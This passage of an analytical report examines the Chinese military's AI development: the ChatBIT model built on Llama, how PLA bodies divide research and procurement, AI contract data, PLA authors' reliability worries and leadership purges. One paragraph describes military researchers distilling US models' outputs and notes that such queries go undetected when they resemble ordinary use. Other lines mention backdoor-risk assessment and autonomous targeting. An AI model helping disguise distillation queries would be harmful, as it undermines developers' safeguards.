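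The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chat model also built on Llama-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT's answer correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's was wrong. In another, about a Chinese measure of how much a weapon contributes to combat power, ChatBIT's explanation was detailed and Vicuna's was shallow.

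The researchers concluded that ChatBIT was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. The tests show that adapting the model to Chinese military material worked, but not that an officer could rely on it during an operation. A model adapted this way should beat a general one on Chinese military questions, and an answer can share many words with the reference answer and still get the key fact wrong. The researchers also chose the examples.

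Sunny Cheung attributes ChatBIT to researchers from the academy without naming an institute. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that two of the six authors, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, were affiliated with the academy's Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Other authors came from civilian universities, including the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is probably the "BIT" in the model's name. ChatBIT is therefore better described as a university project with military co-authors than as the institute's own model.

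Meta said the PLA's use of Llama was unauthorized because its license terms prohibit military use. Sunny Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back or see how they are used, so Meta could do little more.

PLA researchers have since been able to choose from many more models. In June 2025 the US threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was very likely using models from Meta and OpenAI for intelligence work, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. Reuters later found signs of DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders, according to BusinessWorld. Good open-weight Chinese models reduce the need for Llama, and American companies have no say in how they are used.

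Chinese military researchers still use American models, however. In the summer of 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers using this method put questions to a strong model and train their own model to give similar answers. They don't need the strong model's weights, so keeping the weights private does not protect a company. It has to detect the questions as they come in, which is difficult if they look like ordinary use.

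## How is military AI research divided, and does the division hold?

Formally, the commission sets the direction, the academy writes doctrine and does research, and the Equipment Development Department turns mature technology into weapons, which state-owned companies build. This division holds fairly well for doctrine and major weapons. It is much looser for research and prototyping, which the academy, the National University of Defense Technology, companies and civilian universities all do.

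### From idea to fielded system

The table covers six stages of AI work. It is a reconstruction based on the bodies' official duties and examples of their work. A dash means there is little or no evidence of a role, though the body may still have one.

| Stage | The commission | The academy | Equipment Development Department | National University of Defense Technology | State defense companies | Civilian universities |
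|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Runs the technology strategy | Advises leaders | Plans weapons development | — | — | — |
| Doctrine | — | Writes it | — | Scholars join the debate | — | — |
| Basic research | Promotes it, may fund it | Does it | Does some | Does it | Some, in their own institutes | Do it |
| Prototypes | Promotes new technology | Builds some software | Manages weapons projects | Builds swarm software | Build weapons and software | Build some under contract |
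| Testing | — | Builds tools to test AI | Manages weapons testing | Tests its own algorithms | Supply simulators | Supply test software |
| Procurement | — | — | Manages it | — | Largest suppliers | Smaller suppliers |

Suppose the PLA wants software that assigns targets to a group of drones. In a simplified account, the commission argues for the idea and writes it into the strategy. The academy works out how commanders should use the software, and its scientists develop the algorithms with university laboratories. A state company then builds the software into a drone, which the Equipment Development Department tests and buys.

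The academy is unusual in both writing doctrine and building technology. The 2017 merger was meant to bring the two closer together, but combining them also gives the academy a reason to favor doctrine that calls for its own inventions. Outside testing would be a useful check on this. The academy also has a team that builds tools for testing AI, but it is unknown whether that team ever evaluates the academy's own systems.

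The National University of Defense Technology combines research and teaching much as a civilian technical university does, but its responsibilities have recently shrunk. In June 2025 the PLA turned the university's College of Information and Communication into a separate university under the Information Support Force, a branch created in 2024 to run military networks. The new university trains technical officers in subjects such as big data and "intelligent vision". The division of labor is therefore still changing, and accounts from before 2024 are partly out of date.

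### Many bodies work on swarms

Research on drone swarms shows how much the roles overlap. The institute's AI research center was working on swarm communications by early 2019, and the academy's joint center in Tianjin works on coordinating unmanned systems. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have tested swarm-control algorithms on real drones. In January 2026 state television reported that a single operator could control more than 200 of them, according to RAND's study of PLA authors' writing on AI, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). The drones flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance targets.

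Civilian and defense universities also work on drone swarming under contract. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones should reorganize its mission, and Beijing University of Technology won one for prototype hardware that helps drones in a swarm navigate together. Both contracts appear in a dataset from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes both drones and swarming software.

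Some of this duplication is sensible. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so underwater drones need different methods from aircraft. Several teams trying different approaches may also find a good one sooner. But duplication can also mean that teams solve the same problem twice without sharing results. Given its official duties, the commission would be a natural body to determine which is happening, but none of these examples shows it doing so.

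### Who wins the contracts?

The contract data are the best numerical test of the official division. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords and had a language model classify each notice, and a person decided wherever the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covered drones, specialized chips and data labeling as well as AI software, but excluded medical systems.

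In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's when the subsidiary disclosed the link. "Nontraditional vendors" are companies that do not report state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
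| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of state-owned enterprises follows by subtraction. Their contract count is an estimate from the average value and the share of notices that disclosed one.)

The established defense sector still leads. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or defense-affiliated research institutions: seven state companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (a national research organization, separate from the Academy of Military Sciences) and three of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close military ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. State-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the disclosed contract value among the 338 organizations.

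The state-owned companies also do their own research, however. Research institutes inside them won $132.9 million, more than half of the companies' disclosed contract value and about three times as much as universities and all other research institutions combined. One such institute, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a $5.1 million contract for a big data system and advertises products to assist military decisions.

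Universities do more than basic research. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets to challenge the AI on drones. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to measure uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the second project was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are.

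Private companies have made some progress in selling complete weapons, the state companies' most protected business. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former aircraft designer from a state company, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of its kind, so it is more an exception to the official division than a sign that it has collapsed.

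The researchers also found that the three types of supplier each won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts they bid on, which they take as evidence against the idea that state companies face little competition. This evidence is weak because the analysis covers only organizations that won at least twice, and each notice names no more than three bidders. The data therefore undercount unsuccessful bidders and would exclude a private company that bid 20 times and never won.

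### What the notices miss

The dataset excludes classified contracts, which probably cover much of the most important work. It is also missing some notices from January to April 2023, and just over a quarter of the notices it contains disclose no value. Those that do disclose a value total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of Chinese military spending.

Award notices are also a poor guide to research that the PLA does itself. If the academy's scientists write a program as part of their salaried work, no company wins a contract, so no notice appears. The academy and the National University of Defense Technology could therefore do a great deal of military AI research and barely appear in supplier data.

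The study sorts contracts by seller, not by which part of the PLA placed the order, so it cannot show how much the Equipment Development Department buys or whether the academy hires the universities it works alongside. The researchers planned a second study of the PLA's requests for bids, which contain more detail about what the buyers want.

AI-related awards rose about 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, but their own counts imply 20). These months give the fairest comparison because the data are missing some of the others. The rise is consistent with growing demand for AI, though the PLA may also have published a larger share of its contracts.

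### What PLA authors say about reliability

Researchers who write about AI in PLA publications expect a lot from it, but many also see problems. Most of the research Wang and colleagues reviewed dealt with the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers working on it hoped that AI would speed up these steps, combine information from different services and coordinate groups of unmanned systems.

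The researchers' most basic worry is that good real-world data are scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose collecting more, simulating some, or designing algorithms that need less. The shortage is also an organizational problem, because exercises and patrols produce the data but many of the people who build models work at universities and institutes. A joint paper by a field unit and the academy, like the 2026 review of multimodal models, may be one way around that.

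Other authors worry about errors that remain even with good data. A model's output can sound confident but be false, or contain mistakes so unlike human ones that users don't think to check for them. A model can also create an "information cocoon", in which officers see only what the system has selected and overlook other explanations. An enemy could feed the model fake signals and maps. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing the risk of backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker control or disrupt a system.

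Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that AI models cannot be held responsible for what they do, so users have to know their models' limits, ask suitable questions and establish clearly who is accountable. Others want the PLA to teach officers more about AI, with standard courses and a library of worked cases.

It is hard to tell how many of these concerns come from the academy. Most of the writers Wang and colleagues identify on reliability and responsibility belong to other PLA schools and institutes. The clearest link to the academy is an April 2025 PLA Daily article by Lu Rui, Wang Liying and Geng Shuai. Wang and colleagues first place it with the academy's Strategic Consultation Center, but later attribute it to authors from a combined-arms brigade in the Eastern Theater Command. Both could be right if the authors came from different units. The article is optimistic. Its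 headline describes unmanned forces moving from a "supporting role" to an "intelligent lead", and the passage Wang and colleagues quote predicts "precise lethality".

The choice of sources also favors other institutions. Only some of the 16 journals belong to PLA-affiliated organizations; the others are prominent AI or defense-industry journals where PLA researchers often publish. The list does not include *China Military Science*, the academy's own journal. The researchers also reviewed all the journal publications of one college at the National University of Defense Technology. For many articles, they could read only an abstract or summary. The study therefore shows more about what PLA engineers work on than about what the academy's doctrine writers think.

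Wang and colleagues found little about escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. PLA researchers may not take these risks seriously, or they may discuss them in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Can AI replace commanders?

According to PLA Daily, AI may sort data and draft options, but a human commander makes the final decision and bears the responsibility. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave commanders the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

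Coverage of AI also grew over the same years, from 967 articles to 2,513. Articles affirming the commander's authority therefore rose only slightly relative to AI coverage, from the equivalent of about 5 percent of it to about 6 percent. Lim counted keywords and phrases, so the figures measure how often the newspaper uses this language, not how strongly each writer meant it.

They also treat the newspaper as expressing a single view. PLA Daily is the CMC's official organ, so its articles are good evidence of the position the institution is willing to print, but poor evidence of what officers believe or whether the academy's doctrine writers agree with its engineers.

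Some PLA authors want to give machines a lot of freedom within that position. Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defense brigade, described a system that would assign weapons to targets and close the kill chain "autonomously". This is compatible with human authority if a commander sets the limits in advance and can step in. But when a swarm is attacking many targets at once, the commander may not have time to step in, in which case the "final decision" is the decision to launch.

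Lim connects the debate to Xi's purges, which by January 2026 had removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior leaders with substantial operational experience. In Lim's view, the purges show that Xi distrusts his commanders, and the turn to AI reflects a hope that machines can make up for their weaknesses. The PLA has its own list of such weaknesses, the "five incapables", which includes officers' inability to judge a situation, make their own operational decisions or handle surprises.

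The PLA probably hopes that AI will help weak commanders, but it is less clear that the purges have anything to do with this. The PLA wanted AI for planning and command years before Zhang and Liu fell, and would have reason to want it even if its commanders were excellent. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions, with no publicized results. Their systematic review stops in July 2025, and the few later examples they add are also public, so the study does not show what the PLA can do in secret or now.

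### The missing directors

The purges have also reached the commission. Its last two known directors, Liu Guozhi and Zhao Xiaozhe, are no longer on the national academies' membership lists. Zhao specialized in information systems for command and control, according to Caixin. This is one of the fields where the PLA most wants to use AI.

The Central Committee's communiqué confirmed in October 2026 that Zhao had been expelled from the party for serious violations of discipline and law, but gave no details of the offense. Liu was not on the list, but this does not clear Liu. Liu sat on the previous Central Committee, so a meeting of the current one would probably have had no reason to rule on the case.

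The same list also includes Zhang Youxia, the first head of the Equipment Development Department. Two others on it led state companies: Lei Fanpei used to chair the shipbuilding group, one of the main winners of AI contracts, and Yuan Jie chaired one of the two big missile and space companies. The purge has therefore hit the bodies that choose, buy and build technology, although nothing in the communiqué connects these cases to AI.

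It is unclear who leads the commission now; Caixin did not name a successor to Zhao. At the academy, Yang Xuejun became president in 2017 and Ling Huanxin was political commissar in 2023. After three years of purges, this information is too old to show who is in charge at the end of 2026.

The removals have probably disrupted management more than research. A laboratory with staff, computers and an approved project can keep working without a director at the commission, which does not run laboratories. The swarm tests at the National University of Defense Technology were reported in the same month that the defense ministry announced the investigation of Zhang Youxia.

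Decisions about future work are more vulnerable to a purge, because proposing a new project, approving it or defending it if it fails becomes riskier. Investigators may also reopen old contracts, which would delay payments and make suppliers nervous. This damage would appear late, as projects that never started or prototypes that nobody bought.

The contract data cannot test this yet. AI-related awards rose between 2023 and 2024, when the purges had already begun, but many of the most senior removals came in 2025 and 2026. Award notices from those two years would help, especially if they showed fewer new development projects while routine purchases continued. Even then, a fall could reflect greater secrecy, and much of the academy's own research would still not appear in the notices.
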